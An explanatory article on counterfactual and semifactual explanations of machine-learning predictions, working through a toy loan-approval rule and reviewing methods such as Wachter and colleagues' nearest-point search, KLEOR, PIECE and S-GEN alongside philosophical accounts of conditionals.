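# Counterfactual and semifactual explanations of machine-learning predictions: single points and sets of alternatives

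## What do factual, counterfactual and semifactual explanations say about a prediction?

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning prediction describes a change to the input that would change the model's prediction, such as "if you had asked for a smaller loan, we would have approved it." A semifactual explanation describes a change that would leave the prediction the same, such as "even if you had asked for half as much, we would still have refused." Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make complex models' outputs understandable to the people who build the models, rely on them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers contrast both with factual explanations, which explain a prediction by the facts as they are, without imagining a change.

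Counterfactuals have received most of the attention. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, cite a count of 350 papers on them. Their own search for work on semifactuals covered philosophy and psychology as well as computer science, and identified 62 core papers.

### The model and its boundary

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function, f, that takes the description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse". The description is made up of features, such as income, age, type of job, or the brightness of each pixel in a picture. A training procedure fits f to past cases, and with many modern methods the result is too complicated for anyone to read. But we can still picture what f does by treating every possible case as a point in a space of inputs, with one axis for each feature. Most points in that space don't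 correspond to any real case, but f can still label them.

In a toy example, a lender looks at two features, yearly income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and approves a loan when income plus twice savings is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 40 + 2 × 5 = 50, so the lender refuses her. She is the query, the input whose prediction somebody wants explained. The rule is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation against it by arithmetic.

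On a graph with income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis, the cases that score exactly 60 form a straight line from an income of 60 with no savings to savings of 30 with no income. The lender approves every case on or above the line and refuses every case below it. This line is the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the model's prediction changes. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the region where the output is ambiguous, just between one label and another. In a neural network with fifty features, the boundary can bend and fold in ways no one can draw, and an explanation of a single prediction then amounts to a little information about where the boundary is relative to the query.

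### Factual explanations: a similar case, or a rule

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) separates answers to "why" from answers to "why not". If Alice is refused a loan, "she earns $20,000" answers "why", and "she could have had the loan if she earned $35,000" answers "why not". Factual explanations answer "why", but the term covers two rather different kinds of explanation.

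A factual explanation is a similar past case with the same outcome. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical loan system that justifies a refusal by citing an earlier customer who had the same profile, asked for the same amount and was also refused. The toy lender might cite someone with an income of 42 and savings of 4, whom it refused last month on the same score of 50. Formally, the explanation is a recorded case x that is close to the query q and has f(x) = f(q).

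Such a case helps justify the decision by showing that the lender treats similar cases alike. It can also explain a mistake. When an image classifier misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1, Kenny and Keane retrieved the training image that the network represented most similarly, which it had also classified as a 1. But the reader has to guess which features make the cases similar. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters when the model uses the shape. They also warn that retrieving cases by similarity alone can return one for which the model predicts something else, which confuses people instead of reassuring them.

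People also use "factual" for a rule that the query satisfies. For the toy applicant, one such rule is "income at most 45 and savings at most 7". Anyone who fits it scores at most 45 + 14 = 59, so the lender refuses them all, including her. Formally, the rule defines a region R of the input space such that q lies in R and f(x) = f(q) for every x in R. Many other rules meet this condition, such as "income at most 49 and savings at most 5".

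In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) explain a loan refusal with a rule. The applicant is 22, has no job and no car, and wants 10,000. The rule is that the system denies loans above 5,000 to people aged 25 or under who have no job. They read this rule off a small decision tree trained to imitate the model near the query, so it holds exactly for the tree but only approximately for the model.

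### Counterfactual explanations: what would change the outcome

A counterfactual is an altered version x′ of the query with f(x′) ≠ f(q). If the model has more than two labels, the person asking may want a specific one, and then f(x′) must equal that label. If the toy applicant's income rises to 50 and her savings stay at 5, her score is 60. The lender can tell her, "If your income were 50, we would approve the loan."

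Savings of 10 with her present income would also change the prediction, as would an income of 46 with savings of 7. All three are counterfactuals in the loose sense, though some researchers include nearness in the definition. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

Counterfactuals are especially useful to someone who has received an unwanted decision. Showing a refused applicant a similar applicant who was also refused doesn't tell her what to change, whereas "an income of 50" gives her a target. Steps by which a person can turn an unwanted decision into a wanted one are called recourse. Not every counterfactual provides it. Guidotti and colleagues' 22-year-old could have the loan if he or she were over 25 and asked for no more than 5,000, but the applicant can only wait to meet the age condition.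 The definition of a counterfactual also compares f at two inputs without considering how the change comes about, such as whether a higher income would bring higher savings or more debt. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, call this approach non-causal. Some methods do model causes, but in practice somebody has to estimate the causal relations from data or get them from experts.

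### Semifactual explanations: what would not

A semifactual is an altered version x′ of the query q with f(x′) = f(q). With an income of 49, the toy applicant would score 59 and still be refused, so the explanation is "Even if your income were 49, we would still refuse." In whole thousands, 49 is the highest her income can go without changing the answer.

The usual defence of a semifactual explanation is that it corrects a false idea of what matters. In an example from Aryal and Keane's *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank refuses someone a loan of $70,000 and adds that it would have refused $10,000 too. The applicant learns that the amount was not the main obstacle and begins to wonder what was, perhaps a credit score. Aryal and Keane seem to have changed their view on this point. Their 2023 survey required a semifactual to hold with other things equal, as a counterfactual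 does, but in 2026 they think it invites people to look for the other features that keep the outcome the same.

A true semifactual can mislead. In the toy case, the applicant could easily conclude from "Even if your income were 49" that income hardly counts, although one thousand more than that would get her the loan. The definition of a semifactual does not rule this out, which is presumably why Aryal and Keane's survey lists not being misleading among the requirements for a good one. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, object more broadly that it is debatable whether semifactuals of refusals give a person useful information, and that they can make the situation look hopeless.

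Kenny and Huang prefer to use semifactuals to explain favourable decisions. Someone whose loan the bank has accepted might like to hear that the bank would still accept it with half the down-payment. Suppose the toy lender approves an applicant with an income of 58 and savings of 8, a score of 74. Her income could fall to 44 before she lost the loan. The semifactual measures this slack, so if she wants to work fewer hours, she knows she can give up 14 thousand of income. Kenny and Huang point out that banks have little reason to volunteer that a smaller down-payment would be enough, since a larger one lowers their risk.

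What exactly makes an altered input a good semifactual is less settled than for counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues write that no universally accepted formalization exists, and the candidates they list part company even on the toy applicant:

- Alfano and colleagues take the greatest change that keeps the prediction. Applied to her income alone, this passes over 49, which is nine away from her actual 40, and picks 0, which is forty away. "Even if you earned nothing, we would refuse" is true and worthless. Artelt and colleagues note that the definition needs yes-or-no or categorical features to be meaningful, and yes-or-no features are what Alfano and colleagues assume.
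- Another approach asks for a change to few features that takes the input no farther from the decision boundary. An income of 49 qualifies.
- A third looks for the smallest group of features whose present values settle the outcome whatever the rest may be. Neither of hers does so alone. With income at 40 she gets the loan once savings reach 10, and with savings at 5 she gets it once income reaches 50. Both features have to stay put, and no "even if" sentence is left.

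Kenny and Huang reject the last of these as an account of semifactuals, partly because the features that settle the outcome may be the only ones the person could have changed. Even where the greatest-change definition makes sense, it can produce ties. Alfano and colleagues describe a firm whose model turns down only people who want part-time work and ask for $5,000 a month or more. The model accepts an applicant who wants full-time, on-site work and asks for less than that. It would also have accepted her if she had wanted full-time, remote work at the higher salary, or part-time, remote work at the lower one. Both alternatives change two of her three features, so they tie under the definition.

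### Words that shift

The word "semifactual" goes back to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in *Counterfactuals and Dispositions* describes semifactuals as conditionals "with false antecedents and true consequents". In the toy example, the antecedent, or if-clause, is false because the applicant's income is not 49, and the consequent, the rest of the sentence, is true because the lender does refuse her. Goodman used "counterfactual" in a narrower sense that excluded semifactuals, but allowed that it is often convenient to include them.

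The distinction is still not fully settled. Aryal and Keane treat the semifactual as a special case of the counterfactual, since it also runs counter to the facts, and suggest "outcome-counterfactual" for the kind in which the outcome changes. They add that philosophers have argued over whether semifactuals and counterfactuals really differ. Computer scientists mostly treat them as distinct, using "counterfactual" when the prediction changes and "semifactual" when it doesn't.

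Some "even if" sentences are true because the if-clause is irrelevant to the outcome. Gundersen and Kallestrup call these irrelevant semifactuals and observe that the outcome would be the same whether the if-clause were true or false. In machine learning, Mertes and colleagues generate alterfactual explanations, which change only irrelevant features, and change them as much as possible, while keeping the prediction and the distance to the decision boundary the same. Their example is a credit applicant who is told that the decision would be the same whatever her skin colour. The counterfactual "you would get the credit with a higher income" does not establish this.

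All these definitions assume that two predictions are either the same or different. They do not suit a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, because almost any change to the input changes the number slightly. In *Explanation sets*, Fernández, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2022) instead measure how similar two predictions are. They draw counterfactuals from inputs whose predictions are dissimilar to the original prediction, and semifactuals from inputs whose predictions are similar to it.

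### One input or many

A point explanation describes one altered input, with a value for every feature. For example, "If your income were 50" refers to the input with income 50 and savings 5. A region explanation describes a set of altered inputs, as in "If your income were at least 50", which covers that input and every other with a higher income. The region is usually a box, with an interval for each numeric feature and a list of allowed values for each categorical one. Whether an explanation describes a point or a region is independent of whether it is factual, counterfactual or semifactual.

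| | One input | A set of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Income 42, savings 4: refused | Income at most 45, savings at most 7: all refused |
| Counterfactual | Income 50, savings 5: approved | Income at least 50, savings at least 5: all approved |
| Semifactual | Income 49, savings 5: refused | Any income up to 49, savings 5: all refused |

Ordinary sentences often leave features out, so it can be unclear whether they describe one input or a set of inputs. "If your income were 50" picks out a single input only if the listener assumes that the applicant's savings stay at 5. If she spends some of them and has 4 left, she scores 58 and the lender refuses her. An income of 60 would be enough whatever her savings. Amgoud and Cooper include this distinction in a taxonomy of five types of counterfactual. The new values may change the prediction when they are put into the original input, or they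 may change it in every input that contains them. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only the first, weaker property.

A claim about a single point can be true when the same claim about the corresponding region is false. The toy lender's score never falls as income rises, so an applicant approved at 50 would also be approved at any higher income. But a model fitted to messy data might approve at 50, refuse at 55 and approve again at 60. Then "if your income were 50" would be correct, but "at least 50" would be false. A single query to the model can check the first claim. The second covers every income from 50 upward, so testing a handful of them isn't enough unless one knows something more about the model.

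## Why does the usual counterfactual method return one nearest point?

Most counterfactual methods give a point explanation, and many build on *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Writing about European data-protection law, Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to be able to explain automated decisions without revealing how their models work. They proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision, which they found by minimising a formula whose best solution is the nearest input that gets the wanted prediction.

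### The 2017 recipe

The recipe applies to models that produce a number, such as a predicted grade or a risk of diabetes. Call this number f(x) for the query x, and call the number the person would like to see y′. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered input x′ that gives the lowest value of this loss:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part of the loss is the squared gap between the prediction for x′ and the wanted prediction, y′. The second part, d, is the distance between x′ and the query. The weight λ sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. When λ is tiny, the loss is lowest at the query, where the distance is zero. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for x′, then raise λ and repeat until the prediction is close enough to y′.

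In the toy lender example, the applicant has an income of 40, savings of 5 and a score of 50. Let f be the score and y′ the 60 she needs. Suppose a typical spread is 10 for income and 2 for savings, and let d be the change in income divided by 10 plus the change in savings divided by 2. For any λ up to 0.005, the solution leaves her unchanged. Her income rises to 45 at λ = 0.01, 49.5 at 0.1 and 49.95 at 1. Her savings stay at 5 throughout, because raising the score by one point adds 0.25 to the distance through savings but only 0.1 through income. No finite λ brings her score to 60, so the lender would still refuse her at an income of 49.95. Anyone using this method has to set y′ slightly past the boundary, or at least check the final answer against the model's decision.

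With a neural network, nobody can solve for x′ by hand, so the search starts from some input and moves downhill on the loss in small steps, using the same kind of algorithm that trains the network. It can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest one, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They remark that the dips could serve as a diverse set of counterfactuals. The procedure may well find several answers, then, before returning one. For the toy lender it would find only one, because the loss has a single dip.

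Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD of income, for example, is the median difference between each person's income and the median income in the data, ignoring sign. A feature that varies a lot from person to person can then change a lot without adding much distance, and a few very high incomes don't distort the scale. Adding up absolute changes also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to explain. The formula fails when more than half the people share the same value of a feature, because the MAD is then zero.

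### Nearest by which measure?

The choice of d can determine which counterfactual the applicant is given. This table shows her distance, under three measures, from three inputs that all score exactly 60.

| Income and savings | Raw changes added up | Straight-line distance | Changes divided by typical spread, then added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 42 and 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
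| 50 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Each input is the nearest approved input by one of the measures. If the lender adds up raw changes, it will tell her to double her savings. If it uses straight-line distance, it will tell her to raise her income a little and her savings a lot. If it uses scaled changes, it will tell her to bring her income to 50.

Raw changes depend on the units. If the lender recorded savings in hundreds of euros instead of thousands, going from 5 thousand to 10 thousand would count as a change of 50, and adding up raw changes would now favour income. Dividing by the spread fixes this, but it makes the explanation depend on who else is in the data. If the lender's customers differed more in their savings, with a typical spread of 6 thousand instead of 2 thousand, the nearest approved input would be the one with savings of 10 thousand, even though the applicant and the lender's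 rule were the same.

Wachter and colleagues show the same thing with a real dataset. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their grade-point average before law school and their score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. A prediction of 0 means an average grade. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a predicted grade of −0.57. They asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0:

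- With straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6.
- When they scaled the changes by each feature's standard deviation, it was 2.9 and 34.1.
- With the MAD, it was an LSAT score of 34.9 and no change to the grade-point average.

A grade-point average of 8.4 is impossible on a scale that normally ends at 4. The raw distance favours it because grade-point averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change to them adds little to the distance.

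The search also mishandled race, which the dataset codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. It treated race as an ordinary number and gave this student a value of −1. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the nearer result. For both black students in their example, the final counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

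The paper that introduced the nearest-point method calls the MAD distance a sensible first choice to refine for each task, without claiming it is the right one. It notes that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without agreeing. It also recommends offering several counterfactuals, because in many situations a diverse set will be more informative than the theoretically ideal closest one. For example, the closest might depend on something the person cannot change, even though a change to something else would also have worked.

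### How many methods return only one

Most researchers did not follow that recommendation, at least at first. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, compared 29 methods and marked only 8 as able to return several counterfactuals for one query. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, also found that most methods return only one.

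*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) lists 33 methods that return several counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues looked only for such methods, so the list doesn't show what share of all methods they make up, but it does show that they are no longer rare. The classification is also somewhat arbitrary. Verma and colleagues mark a method by Ustun and colleagues as returning one counterfactual, while Laugel and colleagues list it because you can run it again and exclude the earlier answers, which you could also do with many other methods.

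Even recent methods for finding several counterfactuals may start with one. *DCFO* (2025) describes a method for explaining why a record counts as an outlier. The basic version returns a single counterfactual, and an extension repeats the search in other regions of the input space to find more.

### Why one answer is convenient

The simplest reason the method returns one point is that it defines the explanation as whatever minimises a loss, and usually only one point does. To get five, you have to decide how they should differ from one another, and the original loss has no term for that.

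Later researchers mostly kept the minimisation and added terms to the loss. Wachter and colleagues had already pointed out that an altered input should be possible as well as close. In image recognition, the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that cause the classifier to make mistakes. These pictures seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Verma and colleagues describe how researchers added penalties for changing many features and for straying from the training data, and restricted the search to features a person can change. However many terms the loss has, it still gives each candidate a single number, and the method returns the candidate with the lowest number.

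Laugel and colleagues think researchers pay too little attention to how they combine these criteria. To show that the choice matters, they picked one query at random from each of two datasets and combined two criteria in different ways: closeness to the query and how densely the data surround the counterfactual. They tried a weighted sum, the closest point with a minimum density, the densest point within a maximum distance, and each criterion alone. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data. Two queries are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to show that choosing the criteria does not determine the counterfactual. When closeness and density conflict, there is a range of inputs for which you cannot improve one without worsening the other, and the rule for combining them picks a single input from that range.

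Another reason is the belief that people find short explanations easier to use. Wachter and colleagues wanted a counterfactual to contain the least information that could change a decision. They pointed out that people can hold around seven items in working memory, while a modern network may have more than ten million parameters. Verma and colleagues also cite the argument that shorter explanations are easier to understand, though none of the papers they collected included a user study.

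But brevity is a much stronger reason to change few features than to offer only one alternative. For the toy applicant, savings of 10 and an income of 50 each involve a single change, so neither gives a shorter explanation. And "an income of at least 50" is hardly longer than "an income of 50", although it covers many more inputs. In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, a program recommends the beach on hot days and never otherwise. "If it were not hot" covers both mild and freezing weather, and is shorter than naming them separately.

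Benchmarks probably reinforce the habit of returning one point. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on 18 datasets. Its main measures are validity, distance from the query, the share of features changed, and plausibility, meaning how likely the altered input is under a model of the data. All of these can be calculated for one altered input at a time. The comparison includes DiCE, a well-known method designed to return a diverse set, but none of these measures captures that diversity. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), researchers generally present a new method by showing that it beats older ones on selected measures. If those measures apply to single points, researchers have little to gain by returning anything else. Benchmarks can't explain how the habit began, though, and some do measure diversity,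 including Guidotti's comparison.

### What "closest possible world" meant in philosophy

Wachter and colleagues also describe their ideal counterfactual as a closest possible world in which the model returns a different score. The phrase comes from philosophical theories of when an "if" sentence is true. The best known are those of Robert Stalnaker, in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), and David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Both philosophers compare possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how similar they are to the actual world.

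For Stalnaker, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest world where A is true. He assumes that there is exactly one such world, provided A is possible. Lewis rejected this assumption because two worlds can be equally close. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and neither seems closer to the way things were. Lewis also thought there might be no closest world. Suppose a printed line is slightly less than an inch long. For any world where it is longer than an inch, there is a closer one where it exceeds an inch by less.

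Lewis therefore tests the sentence on a set of worlds. It is true if A is impossible, or if some world where A and C both hold is closer than any world where A holds and C doesn't. If several worlds tie for closest, C has to be true in all of them. Stalnaker later dealt with ties by allowing that it may be indeterminate which world is closest. The sentence is then definitely true only if C is true in every tied world, as Lewis also requires.

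Both of Lewis's problems can arise at the toy lender. If the typical spread of savings were 5, raising her score by a given amount would add the same distance whether she did it through income or savings. Every input on the boundary between an income of 40 with savings of 10 and an income of 50 with savings of 5 would then tie for nearest. If the lender approved only scores above 60, and money could be divided indefinitely, there would be no nearest approved input, because an income of 50.01 would be enough, but 50.001 would also be enough and would be nearer.

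Neither theory gives a good reason for choosing one altered input as the explanation. Stalnaker and Lewis start with an if-clause and use closeness to work out what would follow. To judge "if your income were 50, we would approve the loan", they look at the closest worlds where the applicant's income is 50, perhaps those where her savings are still 5, and check whether the lender approves. This helps to justify holding the other features fixed, as counterfactual methods normally do. But a counterfactual method starts with the approval and searches for an if-clause that would lead to it. If the other features are held fixed, "if your savings were 10, we would approve the loan" and "if your income were 60, we would approve the loan" are just as true as the first sentence. Even Stalnaker's assumption, which gives one closest world for each if-clause, doesn't rank the if-clauses.

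Lewis's views on explanation do not favour a single answer either. In his later essay *Causal Explanation* (1986), he argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which usually contains many causes. Which of them we mention depends on what the listener wants to know.

Amgoud and Cooper represent "Lewisian" counterfactuals in their own framework as the set of all changes that alter the prediction and lie within some fixed distance of the query. With scaled changes and a limit of 2.3, the toy applicant's set would include an income of 50 with savings of 5 and an income of 42 with savings of 9, but not savings of 10 with her present income. This is a loose reading of Lewis, who has no fixed limit and looks further out or less far depending on how far away the if-clause first becomes true. Like Lewis's account, though, it allows more than one world to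 be considered.

### What a method can promise

We can also ask whether the single point follows from more basic requirements. Amgoud and Cooper set out nine such requirements, which they call axioms, and prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them. The usual methods satisfy three compatible axioms: they always return something, the values they return all differ from the query's, and putting those values into the query changes the prediction.

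Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method meets these three requirements exactly when it ranks every change that meets the last two requirements above every change that doesn't, and then returns whatever ranks highest. It can rank changes by distance, for example, or by the number of features changed. Several changes can tie for first place, and a method that ranked all the successful ones equally would return them all. None of the nine axioms limits the number of answers. The usual method returns a single point because of the ranking it uses and a decision to return only one answer if there is a tie.

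The axioms rule out a guarantee that many people might want from a counterfactual, namely that the new values will change the prediction whatever happens to the other features. No method can offer this guarantee while also always returning an answer and mentioning only new values. A small classifier from Amgoud and Cooper's appendix illustrates why. It has two yes-or-no features and gives one label if both are "no", another if exactly one is "yes", and a third if both are "yes". If the query is "no, yes", changing the first feature to "yes" changes the label, but "yes, no" also has "yes" as its first feature and gets the same label as the query. Changing the second feature to "no" fails for the same reason, and changing both produces "yes, no". A method that must offer the guarantee therefore can't return an answer for this query.

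A method that always returns new values also can't give the same explanation to everyone who received the same decision, because a value that is new to one refused applicant may be one that another already has.

The toy lender's rule is simple enough to make the guarantee possible, and an income of 60 would provide it. But a method that returns the nearest point will never suggest 60, because 60 is twice as far from the applicant's present income as 50 is.

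## How do semifactual methods choose the point they return?

A counterfactual method can look for the nearest input with a different prediction. The same approach doesn't work for semifactuals, because the nearest input with the same prediction is the query itself. Requiring the method to change something isn't enough, because the change can be too small to matter. The toy applicant has an income of 40 and a score of 50, and needs a score of 60. "Even if your income were 41, we would still refuse" is true, but nobody would have expected one more thousand to change the decision. "Even if your income were 49, we would still refuse" tells her more, because it takes her almost to the decision boundary and rules out a larger increase that she might have hoped would be enough. Since the toy lender's score never falls as income rises, a refusal at 49 also implies a refusal at 41.

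Semifactual methods therefore look for a distant input that keeps the prediction, and most try to concentrate the change in one feature, so that it's clear what the "even if" is about. But choosing by distance alone doesn't ensure a sensible direction, and would mean returning an income of 0 rather than 49. The methods differ largely in how they choose the direction.

### Past cases that make a stronger argument

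The earliest methods come from case-based reasoning, in which a program classifies a new case by looking up similar past cases and can then cite one of them as its explanation. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) give the example of a friend who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. She could mention someone just like you who was over the limit, but her argument is stronger if that person had drunk less than you. This is an a fortiori argument, because a conclusion that held in a less clear-cut case should certainly hold in yours. The ideal case to cite therefore lies between the query and the decision boundary.

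An older program, Explanation Oriented Retrieval, had experts specify how convincing a given difference in each feature would be. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred its cases to the nearest neighbour in eight comparisons out of nine, the exception being a neighbour identical to the query. But the experts had to write a separate measure for every combination of feature and class.

KLEOR avoids this work by using the nearest miss, which is roughly the most similar past case from a different class. It has three variants:

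- Sim-Miss returns the case from the query's class that is most similar to the nearest miss. This can go wrong if the class occupies several separate regions, because the chosen case may lie on the far side of the nearest miss.
- Global-Sim also requires the case to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is.
- Attr-Sim makes that comparison feature by feature, and prefers cases that pass it on as many features as possible.

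Cummins and Bridge tested these on data about 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, including their weight, what they had drunk and a breathalyser reading. Thirty staff and students then compared pairs of explanations and judged which case better convinced them of the prediction. Each method appeared in 90 comparisons. Sim-Miss won 61, Attr-Sim 57, Global-Sim 36 and the older program 14, so the extra conditions didn't make the explanations more convincing. All the predictions the participants saw were correct, so the test can't show whether the same kind of case would have convinced them of a wrong one.

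Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, estimate the boundary near the query instead. They fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns features into a probability, to the cases around the query, then return the neighbour in the query's class that is closest to the estimated boundary. For the toy applicant, this might be a man with an income of 47 and savings of 6, whom the lender refused on a score of 59. He was better off than her on both counts, so his refusal is a strong argument for hers, but the "even if" now involves two changes.

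A recorded case is at least realistic, but a suitable one may not exist. In Cummins and Bridge's tests, the KLEOR variants failed to find one for 20% to 41% of queries and returned the nearest neighbour instead.

### Stopping just short of a counterfactual

Other methods construct an input. Kenny and Keane's PIECE does this for image classifiers. It examines the features that a neural network has extracted from the image and finds those that would be unusual in the class on the other side of the boundary, meaning that their values have a probability below 5% in that class. PIECE changes these features to their expected values in the other class, starting with the least probable, as long as doing so favours that class. For a semifactual, it stops when the next change would alter the prediction. A second network, trained to generate realistic images, then turns the altered features into a picture.

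In one example, the classifier correctly recognises a handwritten 9. The semifactual is a 9 whose loop is so open that it looks rather like a 4, but the classifier still labels it 9. Kenny and Keane measured a semifactual's distance from the original by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels. On 60 handwritten digits, PIECE's semifactuals were farther away than those of two rival methods, but this was not a demanding comparison because the rivals were designed to make minimal changes. Kenny and Keane also found that some measures of plausibility got worse as the semifactuals moved farther from the original.

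### As far as possible along one feature

Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey introduced the Most Distant Neighbour, a deliberately simple method intended as a baseline. It goes back to recorded cases but looks for distance directly. Each feature takes a turn as the key feature, k. The method divides the cases in the query's class into those with higher values of k and those with lower values, and gives each case x this score:

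same(q, x) / F + |x_k − q_k| / (largest such difference in the group)

Here same(q, x) is the number of features on which the case x and the query q roughly agree, and F is the total number of features. The first part is larger when more of the other features stay roughly the same, and the second is larger when the key feature changes more. The method finds the best case for each feature and returns the best of those.

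Suppose the toy lender has refused three other people with savings of 5, whose incomes were 12, 45 and 49. The person with an income of 45 scores 1/2 + 5/9, or about 1.06, and the person with 49 scores 1/2 + 9/9 = 1.5. But the person with 12 also scores 1.5, as the farthest case in the lower group. The formula therefore scores "even if your income were 49" and "even if your income were 12" equally, although a lower income would be expected to lead to refusal anyway.

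Aryal and Keane compared the Most Distant Neighbour with the three KLEOR variants and the method of Nugent and colleagues, using every record in seven datasets (392 to 39,239 records each) as a query. Each method largely did well on what it was built to optimise. Of the six measures, the Most Distant Neighbour came first on two measures of distance from the query and on its own scoring formula. The KLEOR variants did relatively well on closeness to the nearest miss, which is what they aim for.

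The Most Distant Neighbour did badly at keeping the other features fixed. On three datasets, every semifactual it returned differed from the query in at least three features. Aryal and Keane later revised the formula to divide the score by the number of features that differ.

### Several semifactuals, and changes people want

In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) return several semifactuals for each query. They study models with a reject option, which make no prediction when their certainty is too low. For example, a phishing filter might pass a doubtful email to the IT department instead of classifying it. Each semifactual describes an altered version of the email that the filter would still not classify.

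One semifactual method minimises a loss that penalises an altered input if the model would now accept it, or if the model is less certain about it than about the original. The second penalty is meant to keep the altered input at least as close to acceptance as the original. The loss also penalises changing more than a chosen number of features and rewards distance from the original. After finding one semifactual, the method repeats the search with a penalty for changing the same features again.

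Artelt and Hammer generated three semifactuals per query on four datasets. With one of their three classifiers, fewer than half of the semifactuals were valid on two of the datasets. The researchers caused the rejections by adding noise to 30% of the features, and the semifactuals mostly changed other features. Three features chosen at random would also have missed most of the noisy ones, though Artelt and Hammer see this result as evidence that the method can identify irrelevant features.

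Kenny and Huang's method, S-GEN, is meant for favourable decisions and chooses the direction of change according to what the person would like. It maximises gain, which is how much the person would benefit from the change. For someone who wants more time with their family, working fewer hours while keeping the loan is a positive gain, and working more hours is a negative one. Somebody has to specify what counts as a gain for each person.

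Gain also accounts for the consequences of a change. The approved toy applicant, with an income of 58 and savings of 8, could let her income fall to 44 if her savings stayed the same. But if she had to use 1 thousand of her savings for every 5 thousand of income she gave up, her income could fall only to 48, where her savings would be 6 and her score exactly 60. If she then acted on the semifactual "even if your income were 44", she would lose the loan.

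S-GEN returns a set of m semifactuals and chooses them by maximising this quantity:

(average of plausibility × gain) + γ × diversity

Diversity is the average distance between the semifactuals, and γ sets its weight. Because plausibility is multiplied by gain, a very large benefit can't make up for an absurd suggestion. S-GEN also requires inputs close to each semifactual to get the favourable decision, so that a small change in circumstances doesn't invalidate the advice.

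Kenny and Huang tested sets of one to ten semifactuals on three datasets. S-GEN beat adapted versions of PIECE, Artelt and Hammer's method and the counterfactual method DiCE on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity, but none of those three methods had been designed for this task. In these tests, Kenny and Huang measured gain as distance from the query, after restricting which changes were allowed, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would want the changes.

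### Do counterfactuals help to find semifactuals?

KLEOR and PIECE both use the other side of the boundary as a guide. In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) tested whether this produces better semifactuals by comparing four methods that use counterfactuals with four that don't, on the same seven datasets as before. They measured distance from the query, plausibility, robustness to small changes in the query, the number of features changed, and how easily the semifactual could be confused with a counterfactual.

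They concluded that counterfactual guidance did not determine how well a method performed. Methods with and without it alternated in the overall ranking. A revised Most Distant Neighbour, which uses no counterfactuals, came first. C2C-VAE, which uses a neural network to blend the query with an example from the other class, came second. The method of Nugent and colleagues, by then 15 years old, came third. No method did well on every measure. C2C-VAE was the most robust and produced distant semifactuals, but it changed the most features and its results were easily confused with counterfactuals. S-GEN, which had ranked first in every comparison in its own paper, did not make the top three.

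A semifactual can do well on one measure and still be useless. Artelt and Hammer's method came first or tied for first at changing few features on six of the seven datasets, but its semifactuals were the closest to the query on all seven, like telling the applicant that an income of 41 would not have changed the decision. They may be so close partly because Artelt and Hammer designed the method to explain why a model declines to make a prediction, rather than to explain ordinary predictions.

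This comparison shows that a method can do well without a guide, but it can't isolate the effect of guidance, because the eight methods differ in many other ways and Aryal and Keane didn't run any of them both with and without a guide. Methods that return recorded cases produced more plausible semifactuals than methods that generate new inputs, largely because plausibility was measured by distance to the nearest training case.

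### Naming the feature that keeps the prediction in place

None of these methods explains why such a large change leaves the prediction the same. Aryal and Keane's 2026 method, Informative Semi-Factuals, is meant to explain this by naming a second feature. In their example, a bank approves a $20,000 loan for Mark, whose credit score is 550. It would have refused him $70,000. The bank could tell Mark that it would have lent him even $65,000 because his credit score is good enough.

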